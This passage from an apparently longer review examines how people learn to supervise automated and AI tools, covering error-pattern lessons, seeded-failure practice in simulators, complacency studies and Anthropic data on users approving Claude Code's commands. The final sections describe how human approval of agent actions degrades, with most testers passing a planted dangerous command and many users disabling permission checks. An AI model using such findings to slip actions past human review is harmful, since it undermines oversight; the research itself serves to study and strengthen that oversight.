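4. Learners practised the task and read a card listing the AI's accuracy, both overall and on particular kinds of case.
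5. For each region, learners answered one example with the AI's answer in view and found out whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the description and the advice, and could look through more examples.
6. Learners repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people decided whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light, and an image-recognition program gave its own answer. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Some groups also saw a region's advice on screen whenever a test case fell into that region.

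| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, lessons and on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, on-screen advice only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, the only statistically significant improvement over working with the AI untrained. Another group read no descriptions but practised with feedback on examples selected by a different program, and reached 80.4%. The difference of about two points between the two groups could be chance, so the experiment does not show that the descriptions worked better than ordinary practice. It also did not measure catch rates. People who took the lessons accepted the AI's answer more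 often than untrained people, so some of their gain may have come from rejecting fewer correct answers.

The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations, which often included expressions of uncertainty, had already shown people when to doubt it. They also cite the wide gap in ability between the people and the AI as a possible reason. The on-screen advice alone seemed to make people less accurate and slowed them by about six seconds a question, though the drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

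### Why the exam lessons failed

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated the failure on exam questions. They first asked whether language models have error patterns worth teaching. A useful pattern needs high coverage, meaning it accounts for a large share of the model's errors. It also needs a high error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones among the questions that fit the pattern. They set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so the model had to be wrong on at least a third of those questions.

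GPT-3.5 did have such patterns. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, five skills met the threshold and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a more capable model, had only one such skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Learning that one pattern would not help a supervisor catch the other 89%. Among three models from Anthropic, the most capable had four such skills and the other two had seven each. These results come from old models and a single set of problems, but they suggest that the errors of better models may be harder to summarise in a few rules.

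The lessons may also have been inaccurate. Stringham and colleagues compared automatically written descriptions with the known patterns and rated the match from 1 to 5. The method used for the exam lessons averaged 3.25 at best, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. A simpler method, giving a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common, scored close to 4 in several tests.

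Judging the lessons by people's final answers was a further problem, because someone may know that the AI will get a question wrong but be unable to answer it either. So Stringham and colleagues gave the original lessons to 20 people, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and asked them to predict when the AI would fail. Eighteen predicted better after the lessons. The study had no comparison group that went without lessons, and it used the same questions before and after, so repetition may explain some of the gain. Predicting failures is still useful to a supervisor who can pass doubtful cases to a specialist.

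The average also included some large declines. The share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, while it rose from 13% to 87% on global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics. Stringham and colleagues think people applied the descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not fit. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise cites research in which people struggled to predict how a language model would do in one field from its successes and failures in another. A lesson about where a tool fails therefore needs to include similar-looking cases where it succeeds, which trainers can provide alongside seeded failures.

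### Choosing what to check

Supervisors who receive no such lessons have to guess where the tool fails. Twelve people had to do this in the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. All had graded students' work in psychology or computer science, so only the tool was new to them. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

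Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt that the AI had only created extra work. One participant admitted slipping back into old grading habits because of how the answers were laid out. Another thought overseeing the system would have been easier with more information about it.

When they discussed the task afterwards, all four groups preferred to check only some of the answers. They proposed checking unusual answers and those with no marks or full marks, because they expected the AI to do worse on these. One group wanted to focus on cases where too low a mark would make a student fail. In the second session, they designed checking screens with ways to sort and group the answers. Some designs showed the AI's confidence so that people could start with the least certain grades.

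The workshops did not measure how many grading errors anyone caught, or whether the AI did worse on the answers where participants suspected it would. The participants knew from their experience as graders which answers were hard for a person to mark, but an AI may do badly on different ones.

Checking only suspicious cases also makes it hard to discover that the suspicions are wrong. Suppose a tool makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs, and a supervisor checks only the 200 outputs she considers risky, which contain six of the errors. She can catch at most 60% of the errors, and her checks won't reveal the other four. If she also checks 40 of the remaining 800 outputs at random, she will come across one of these unexpected errors about once in every 5,000 outputs the tool produces.

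## Practising on failures before they happen

A supervisor can learn where a tool fails from lessons and written descriptions. Trainers can also seed practice tasks with failures, so that she experiences the tool's mistakes herself. This teaches her part of the error pattern and may also change her habits, since someone a tool has already misled has reason to check it more carefully.

The best-known review of the subject, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), seems to leave little hope for this approach. It concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that both occur in experts as well as beginners. The claim about training could mean that it has no effect on automation bias, or only that it never removes the bias completely. A trainer needs to know which,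 because a course that halves the errors may be well worth running. Much of the evidence comes from Manzey's own laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology.

### A simulated life-support system

The Berlin experiments used a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within set limits. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, and the supervisor has to identify the fault and order the right repair. A diagnostic aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends what to do. The supervisor can check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes. Each reading stays hidden until she clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer can log what she looked at and when. She also has two small side tasks, such as writing down a reading every minute,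 which compete for her attention.

The participants were engineering students who had never used the simulation. They were new to the tool and to the system it managed, although their studies probably made both easier to learn.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained and tested 24 students in two four-hour sessions on different days. In the first session, the students learned to find and manage faults by hand. The second began with three 20-minute practice units with the aid, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that the students should cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly for half of the students, but for the other half it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. To make sure this second group noticed the failures, the researchers had them write down every fault they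 found and told them after each unit how well they had done.

A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Bahner and colleagues counted an omission error if a student had not acknowledged a fault the aid had missed before a reading went past its outer limit.

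| | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |

Most students who received only the warning were unprepared for the first missed alarm, while most of those who encountered two planted failures during an hour of practice were prepared. The percentages represent 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

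By the second missed alarm, the warned-only group had almost caught up. One failure during the test had apparently taught them what the others had learned during practice. Practising on seeded failures therefore helped mainly with the first real failure. That benefit is large in a spacecraft or a hospital, where the first failure may kill someone, but small where a failure only adds a few minutes of work.

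Failures were also easier to learn from in the simulation than in many jobs. An unnoticed fault kept pushing the readings out of range, so a student who had missed it could still discover it. Supervisors who don't get this feedback, such as recruiters, might miss later errors as easily as the first.

### Why the lesson did not carry over

Practice with missed alarms did not protect students from wrong diagnoses. About 74% of them ordered the repair that the aid wrongly recommended for the last fault, at almost the same rate in both groups. During the first nine faults, both groups had opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis. Individual differences mattered much more than the training. Students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during those faults, compared with 49% for students who accepted it.

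One reason is that the two failures call for different checks. A supervisor has to look at the readings while the aid indicates that all is well to catch a missed alarm, and compare particular readings with the aid's explanation after an alarm to catch a wrong diagnosis. People can easily learn one habit without the other. In this experiment, students who made one type of error were no more likely than the rest to make the other.

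The students also had no evidence against the diagnoses. During training, the aid had missed two faults and correctly diagnosed the other eight, so they had good reason to conclude that the alarm was unreliable and the diagnoses were sound. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable to judge a system's functions separately, because someone who distrusted the whole system after one failure would waste time checking the parts that work. The students had learned the error pattern they were shown, which included missed faults but no wrong diagnoses. The researchers recommend that training include failures of every function the supervisor relies on.

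An earlier Berlin experiment, also with 24 participants, tried the opposite. Half of the participants met wrong diagnoses in practice, and the rest only received a warning. Bahner and colleagues report that the first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but looked at the readings no more often while the aid showed no fault. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. That is only five people, too few for a useful comparison between the groups, so the experiment gives little indication of whether the extra checking prevented errors.

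A later experiment by another team tested for the same effect after a delay. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated industrial process with an aid that either worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, they all took a three-hour test in which the aid both missed faults and misdiagnosed them. Participants who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They may have concluded from training that the aid sometimes overlooks a fault but is right whenever it reports one.

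In that experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) also found that wrong advice reduced accuracy more than missing advice did at the first failure after a run of correct advice. A person who gets wrong advice already has an answer and may see no need to look further, whereas a person who gets no advice has to work one out. These results suggest that a trainer with time for only one type of seeded failure should choose wrong advice. The first Berlin experiment supports this less, since the warned-only students were about as likely to overlook the first missed alarm as to accept the wrong diagnosis. The choice should also depend on which failure the real tool is likely to produce.

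### Looking without seeing

Persuading people to check more is not enough if they take in little of what they look at. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group managed the life-support system by hand throughout. The other three had aids that gave the same diagnoses but did different amounts of the repair work. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses over three 40-minute blocks, the aid gave a wrong one.

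The students had largely followed the instruction to check, opening on average 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm or refute the earlier diagnoses. Yet 18 of the 42 aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked by hand identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The amount of repair work the aid did had no significant effect on how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis.

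According to the click log, students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because the numbers did not fit the diagnosis. Students who accepted it spent no longer than usual. They seem to have kept opening the readings out of routine without taking them in.

The second experiment, with 88 students, tested this explanation. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. The fifth student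 knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it anyway. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

Four people is a small sample, and their answers might reflect faulty memory instead of inattention. A student who noticed the low flow but then accepted the diagnosis could have later remembered the flow as normal. But the timings from the first experiment make inattention more likely. Psychologists have also seen this effect, called inattentional blindness, in other settings. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) in which pilots looked at the flight management system's mode indicator but still made an error about the mode.

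This makes training harder to measure. An employer who required a signature or a click for every check would have found nothing wrong with 11 of the 18 students in the first experiment. A trainer could instead ask learners to state what a reading shows before they see the tool's diagnosis, although the Berlin researchers did not test whether that helps.

People also completed less of a check when it was harder. In the first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a diagnosis required only two readings, and 91.1% when it also required them to adjust the system and observe the effect. In these harder cases, most of the students whose aid carried out repairs by itself opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustments. Training that includes only quick checks may therefore make people seem more thorough than they will be when a proper check takes longer.

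### One early failure

The second experiment also measured how much protection a single failure gives. The students practised managing faults by hand for about four hours. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the same experiment, adds that only students who passed a 45-minute test the next day could continue. Those who passed then practised briefly with the aid, which worked correctly, and received the usual warning.

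For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. A wrong repair left the alarm light red, so anyone who had accepted the diagnosis soon found out. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, depending on the group, followed by another wrong one. The other half saw the same sequence without the early failure, so the wrong diagnosis at the end was their first.

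| Students who accepted the last, wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The early failure cut the share of students who made a commission error from 20% to 5%. The difference is statistically significant, but it rests on 11 errors in total. The number of correct diagnoses in between had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected a longer run of good advice to make people more careless. But even the longer sessions lasted only about two hours, and people may need months of good advice to become careless.

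Students who met the early failure kept checking the aid just as much after their trust in it recovered. Their stated trust fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Throughout the session, they opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had not met the early failure. A survey of trust at the end of the session, just before the last failure, might have suggested that the effect of the early failure had worn off.

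These results show that seeded failures can reduce errors, so the 2010 review's claim is wrong if it means that training has no effect on automation bias. The claim holds up better if it means that training cannot eliminate the bias, since 2 of the 44 students who experienced an early failure still accepted the second wrong diagnosis. Manzey himself wrote with colleagues in 2012 that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

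The Berlin experiments provide less evidence about instructions. Every student who used the aid received a warning, and many still made errors at the first failure. But warnings may have prevented some errors, which the experiments could not show because no group used the aid without a warning.

The error rates varied widely between experiments, although all three used engineering students and versions of the same simulation. The share of students who accepted the first wrong diagnosis they met was 74% in the experiment on missed alarms, 43% in the first experiment of 2012 and 20% in the second. Differences in the aids or entry requirements may explain some of this. A trainer can therefore rely more on the direction of the effect than on any single percentage.

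It is also unclear whether an early failure makes people better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones or just more inclined to reject a diagnosis. In the first experiment of 2012, where no student had met an early failure, the aided students ordered the right repair almost every time the aid was right, so they must rarely have rejected a correct diagnosis. A fair test of seeded failures would need to measure how often people who had met one also order the right repair when the aid is right. Students who had met an early failure did open extra readings, which is encouraging because someone who had only become stricter would have no need for more evidence.

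### Practice without a script

Seeded failures may teach less when learners know exactly what is coming. Pilots often practise emergencies this way because regulations allow highly predictable training sessions. In a NASA test, 18 working Boeing 747 pilots responded well to simulated emergencies presented as they had been in training. When the emergencies were unexpected, their responses were worse and varied much more between pilots.

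Dutch researchers tested whether less predictable practice would help. They put 20 airline pilots in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-engine propeller aircraft, a type most of them had some experience of but did not fly for a living. Each pilot practised 14 short flights with a failed engine or rudder. Ten pilots learned in advance what would fail and how to respond, and practised each type of failure several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. Their failures came in mixed order, with changes in the timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft that failed. They received an explanation after their first attempt at each pair of flights, and then tried again.

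In the main test, all the pilots took off from a short runway with trees beyond it. The right engine gradually lost power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, the pilots had to apply what they had practised to a new situation, for instance by keeping their speed up during the landing. The group with unpredictable practice had taken longer to identify failures during training, but showed better understanding and performance in this test. The training took only half an hour of flight time, according to *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, which appears to describe the same experiment.

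In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a problem unrelated to the practice flights, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Unpredictable practice had helped pilots use the specific knowledge they had practised when surprised, but there was no sign that it had made them better at handling surprises in general. This resembles the Berlin finding that practice with missed alarms did not help with wrong diagnoses.

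Those pilots were dealing with failures of the aircraft itself. van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, applied a similar idea to supervising an autopilot. They gave 45 general aviation pilots two hours of practice, including failures such as a broken sensor that put some of the autopilot's modes out of action. The pilots had to work out what had failed and switch to the most capable mode that still worked. They practised every failure twice, and everyone received the explanation before the second attempt. Only the first attempt differed between the three groups of 15:

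- pilots in the control group heard beforehand what would fail and how to respond;
- pilots in the exploratory group had to work it out alone;
- pilots in the guided group also had to work it out, but received two hints.

In six test flights on the same day, the guided group was significantly more likely than the other two groups to diagnose failures correctly. The group without hints was faster than the control group at selecting the best remaining mode, but had no advantage in diagnosis. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite earlier research in which learners who received too little guidance could not solve the practice problems and so learned little from them.

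A smaller experiment gives a similar impression. *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training* (van Leeuwen, 2020) compared ten private pilots who practised autopilot failures without advance notice with ten who knew what to expect. The first group did somewhat better on new failures and somewhat worse on failures both groups had practised, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, predictable practice can make trainees look better in an examination that repeats the training while leaving them less prepared for other failures.

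Both autopilot experiments tested pilots' ability to diagnose a failure more than their ability to notice one on an ordinary day. The pilots in the larger experiment had spent two hours practising failures and knew the researchers would assess them, so they were probably watching for problems. The Berlin students' task was closer to a working supervisor's, because they had to catch an occasional error after a long run of correct diagnoses.

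### What seeded failures buy, and for how long

The missed-alarm experiment allows a rough estimate of how many errors seeded failures prevent. Suppose 100 supervisors receive only a warning, another 100 also practise with two missed alarms, and both groups then behave as the Berlin students did. At the first real missed alarm, 80 of the warned-only supervisors and 18 of the others would overlook the problem, so the practice would prevent 62 errors. At the second, 22 and 18 would overlook it, so the practice would prevent only four.

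This assumes that supervisors who overlook a problem find out about it. If they never do, and the warned-only group keeps overlooking 80% of missed alarms, the practice would prevent 62 errors at every failure for as long as its effect lasted. Seeded failures are therefore probably most valuable in jobs where real errors stay hidden, but only if the trainer tells learners what they missed.

Practising on failures takes little training time. Two missed alarms fitted into an hour of practice, and in the 2012 experiment a single wrong diagnosis was enough to change how students checked. But a trainer has to repeat the exercise for each function that can fail. It is also unclear how narrowly to define each kind of failure. The experiments show that practice with a faulty alarm does not protect against faulty diagnoses, but they do not show whether practice with one wrong diagnosis protects equally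 well against all others.

Researchers know little about how long the protection lasts. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the day they practised with the aid, the early failure in the 2012 experiment came at most about two hours before the last failure, and van Leeuwen and colleagues tested their pilots straight after training. The longest interval was a week, in the experiment with 45 participants. After that week, what people had practised still seemed to affect their errors, but differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test. None of these experiments tested people again after months of ordinary work, so trainers cannot use them to decide how often to repeat the exercise.

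## Continuing to check: attention over hours and months

Supervisors who have practised on failures and know where a tool goes wrong can still miss an error if they aren't paying attention when it appears. Their attention can lapse within a single shift, even if they remember everything they learned.

### Why people stop looking

Checking takes time and seldom reveals an error. Suppose each check takes 30 seconds and catches 80% of errors. If the tool is wrong once in 100 outputs, the supervisor spends about an hour checking for every error she catches. If the developer reduces that to once in 1,000, she spends more than ten hours. Checking less is sensible if an error takes ten minutes to repair but complacent if it could wipe out a company's customer records, even though the daily work feels much the same in both cases.

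Supervisors also have to divide their attention between checking and other work. A pilot has radio calls to answer, and a programmer who has to approve a command is usually in the middle of something else. Other people quickly notice when supervisors neglect this other work, but may never notice a skipped check.

Even a supervisor with nothing else to do finds it hard to keep watching for something rare, as baggage screeners must when they look for weapons. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020), a research review for NASA, found that people's performance drops considerably when they have to watch closely for long, sometimes in less than 15 minutes. Stress and fatigue narrow their attention further. The review concluded that no pilot can stay fully aware throughout a working day, and that urging pilots to be vigilant will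 not help.

### Complacency within half an hour

The classic laboratory demonstration is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives an early account of the main experiment, in which twenty-four adults with no flying experience did three jobs at once on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off, and watched four gauges for faults.

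Participants practiced by hand for ten minutes before a program took over the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and the program corrected most of them. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the gauge returned to normal. The experiment consisted of four half-hour sessions.

For some participants, the program's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The program therefore missed the same number of faults on average in the constant and alternating conditions.

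In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. After that, people whose program alternated caught significantly more of the faults it missed. They caught over 80% after the fourth block, while the catch rate stayed low for people with the unchanging program. According to the 1993 paper, the gap became substantial at about 20 minutes.

The rarity of missed faults alone cannot explain this result. Among people whose program had constant reliability, those with seven missed faults to catch in each block did no better than those with two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an opinion of a tool early on and stop revising it if the tool behaves consistently. When the researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, people who were used to constant reliability caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the others.

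The effect depended on the competing tasks. In a second experiment, 16 people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the program's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. In the first experiment, the researchers had told participants to focus on the other two jobs, which gave them another reason to neglect the gauges. The researchers had also told them to supervise the program and deal with any fault it missed. Many employers give the same mixed instruction when they introduce a tool to save time and ask staff to check its work.

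A program that misses one fault in eight is much less reliable than most tools people supervise. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore tested what happens when automation fails only once, in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996). One group did all three jobs for 30 minutes, with the gauges automated. They were worse at spotting the failure than people who monitored the gauges under manual control, and more of them caught it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. A second group had only the gauges to watch and did equally well early and late. A third group did a very simple watching task and also did worse towards the end, so people doing a monotonous task got worse even without competing work.

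These results seem to conflict with the Berlin experiments on failure practice, in which a long run of correct diagnoses did not significantly increase errors. One difference is that an alarm alerted the Berlin students when there was a diagnosis to check. In the gauge experiments, nothing signaled the program's failure, and the green "OK" light stayed on.

Moving the display does not seem to solve the problem either. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment that tested whether people missed failures because the automated gauges were at the edge of the screen. The gauges' position made no difference, which suggests that the problem was attention more than where people were looking.

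### More practice, feedback and breaks

If people neglect the gauges because they find the other jobs hard, more practice might free up attention. Singh and colleagues tested this by giving people either 30 or 60 minutes of practice by hand before the automation took over. The longer practice did not reduce complacency. In three later experiments, they again found no significant benefit from longer practice, either by hand or with the automation. In the first of the three, the share of failures people detected fell from session to session and from block to block within a session. People with more practice found the work less demanding, so practice may have made the job easier without improving their supervision.

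Giving people feedback on their performance did not improve detection either. Participants already knew what a gauge fault looked like and had detected most faults by hand, but they missed faults because they were attending to something else. This is probably why feedback did not help here, despite the finding that people need it to learn a tool's weaknesses.

The range of training in these studies was small, and the effect of an extra half hour is weak evidence of what a month of practice would do. Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, repeated the comparison of 30 and 60 minutes with 120 people and three levels of reliability, and reported that high, unchanging reliability increased complacency. Professional experience is a stronger test, but it did not remove the effect either. Singh and colleagues report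 that pilots became complacent on the simulated task much as non-pilots did.

Briefly doing the work by hand helped more. Parasuraman, Mouloua and a colleague (1996) had people work with the same kind of automation for 40 minutes, during which every group detected few of its failures. For the next ten minutes, everyone in one group handled the gauges by hand, while in a second group only those who had been catching too few failures did (under 55%, according to an earlier report of the work). When the automation resumed, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than before, and the benefit lasted for the rest of the session, about 40 minutes.

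It is unclear why this worked. Ten minutes of working by hand may have reminded people what a fault looked like, or drawn their attention back to a part of the screen they had been ignoring. The experiment also did not establish how often a supervisor would need to do this over a working week.

### Pilots whose minds wander

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake and no experience of pacing themselves through a long watch. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance Impossible*, observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring and found that, unlike the volunteers, they did not get steadily worse over time. The pilots missed things when another task interrupted them, and they reported a great deal of mind-wandering when nothing did.

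Many pilots let their thoughts drift mainly when it was unlikely to affect their monitoring. When no such moment came, their thoughts drifted anyway and they missed things. Experience had apparently taught them when they could safely stop paying attention. That skill is useful as long as problems occur at expected times, but an automated tool can fail at any time.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

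Unlike the gauge watchers, supervisors of AI agents often get a reminder to check. Claude Code, a program made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it stops before each action and waits for the user's permission, so in principle the user doesn't have to remember to look.

Anthropic tested how well this works and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

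Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

Anthropic reports that people reject 3% of permission requests in ordinary use. If the testers rejected harmless commands at about that rate, their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones (d′) would be about 0.9 for those who met the dangerous command early in a session and 0.2, little better than chance, for those who met it late. These values are illustrative because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands.

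The fall from 17% to 5% does not directly show that individuals became careless. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked through quickly from the start. Showing each tester several dangerous commands would distinguish between the two explanations, but the first command might put people on their guard, as a single early failure did in Berlin.

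There are also reasons to expect better results from people at work. The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic mentions no training in how to supervise the agent. It was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had less reason to publicise an experiment in which people did well. But these reasons don't easily explain the low catch rate, since more than 86% of the testers approved clearly dangerous commands even though they were professionals and knew they were being evaluated.

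Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They have more reason to read a plan than a permission request, because plans come up less often and affect whether they get the result they want. Many rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach, so the figure does not show that people would catch dangerous plans. It does suggest that the same person can read one kind of request carefully and another carelessly, and that asking less often might get more careful answers.

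### What users do as they gain experience

The experiment covers single sessions. The best available evidence on changes over months is usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let Claude Code carry out every action without asking in about 20% of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

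Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have learned where checking is useful and moved their effort there. The dangerous-command experiment makes this plausible, because a user who stops approving every request may lose very little protection.

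The figures are equally consistent with users checking less. Users who switch off permission requests can intervene only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if people were watching less. Experienced users may also set longer tasks. A 40-minute turn offers many more chances to interrupt than a 45-second one, so users could interrupt more often per turn but less often per hour.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Others interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help (7%). If the 32% share applied equally to new and experienced users, interruptions to supply information or a correction would have risen only from about 1.6% of turns for new users to 2.9% for experienced ones.

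Convenience probably explains part of the rise in automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that the default settings required people to approve each action. Some users may have wanted the agent to act more independently from the start but needed time to find the setting. People who disliked the agent are also less likely to have reached 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting all along.

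Many users seem to want fewer requests of any kind, judging by later figures from Anthropic. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands in advance. Most of these rules were so broad that they let the agent run practically any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. Users who wanted to focus their checks on risky commands would more likely write narrow rules that approved only safe ones.

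Choosing between the two readings requires knowing which turns contained errors. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 turns contain a serious error, and an experienced user interrupts 90 turns. If 40 of her interruptions fall on faulty turns, she catches 80% of the errors. If she interrupts at random, she catches only four or five of the 50. Anthropic's figures would show a 9% interruption rate in both cases.

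A developer could find out by having reviewers grade a sample of turns for errors, then checking which of the faulty turns users had stopped and how soon. A better test would be to plant harmless errors in, say, volunteers' tenth, hundredth and five-hundredth sessions. Following the same people would prevent the results from being skewed by who stays with the product, and recording how often they interrupted correct work would give the false rejection rate. If they caught the same share of errors or more while spending less time checking, they would have learned where to check.

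### Can monitoring be taught?

Airlines have tried to teach monitoring for decades, because on every flight one of the two pilots watches the aircraft's path while the other flies. Mumaw and colleagues searched for training studies with measured results and found only a few strong ones in aviation. Most measured situation awareness, meaning how well a person notices what is happening, understands it and anticipates what comes next. The table shows five of the programmes.

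| Training | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing and monitoring steps, taught to crews and written into an airline's procedures | One fleet against another at a regional airline, after a year | Better scores on several parts of routine pilot checks |
| Video lessons, a game and two simulator flights with debriefing | 8 airline crews against 8 | Better noticing, understanding and thinking ahead |
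| One day in a classroom, with an emphasis on briefings and planning | 8 crews against 35 | 96% against 76% on thinking ahead |
| Online lesson on calling out when the aircraft nears its target altitude | 11 helicopter pilots against 11 | More call-outs, but no fewer missed altitudes |
| 90 minutes of computer lessons and practice | 24 private pilots against 12 | Better awareness, but no better handling of workload |

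So even short training could change what people noticed, or at least what they did. In the 90-minute programme, half of the trained pilots flew the practice scenarios with controls, while the others watched videos of the same flights and imagined flying them. Both methods improved awareness by about the same amount, so people may be able to practise monitoring well without an expensive simulator.

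The helicopter study shows the risk of measuring only the behaviour that a course teaches. Pilots taught to call out 500, 200 and 100 feet before the target altitude did so more often after the lesson, but they still missed their altitudes as often as untrained pilots, and by as much. Similarly, students in the Berlin study could open every reading they needed and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

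The regional airline's programme has the strongest evidence of a lasting effect, because its crews were still doing better after a year. But training wasn't the only thing that helped them, as the airline had also rewritten its operating procedures so that crews routinely set up a monitoring plan with agreed call-outs. The first study took four years, largely because rewriting the procedures was so laborious.

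A follow-up at a major airline tested whether rewriting the procedures was necessary. Crews who learned the steps and had them built into their procedures did somewhat better than crews with standard training. Crews who learned the same steps as a separate routine did worst of the three groups. The training was shorter than in the first study, but the result suggests people are more likely to keep checking if the check is part of a task they already have to do.

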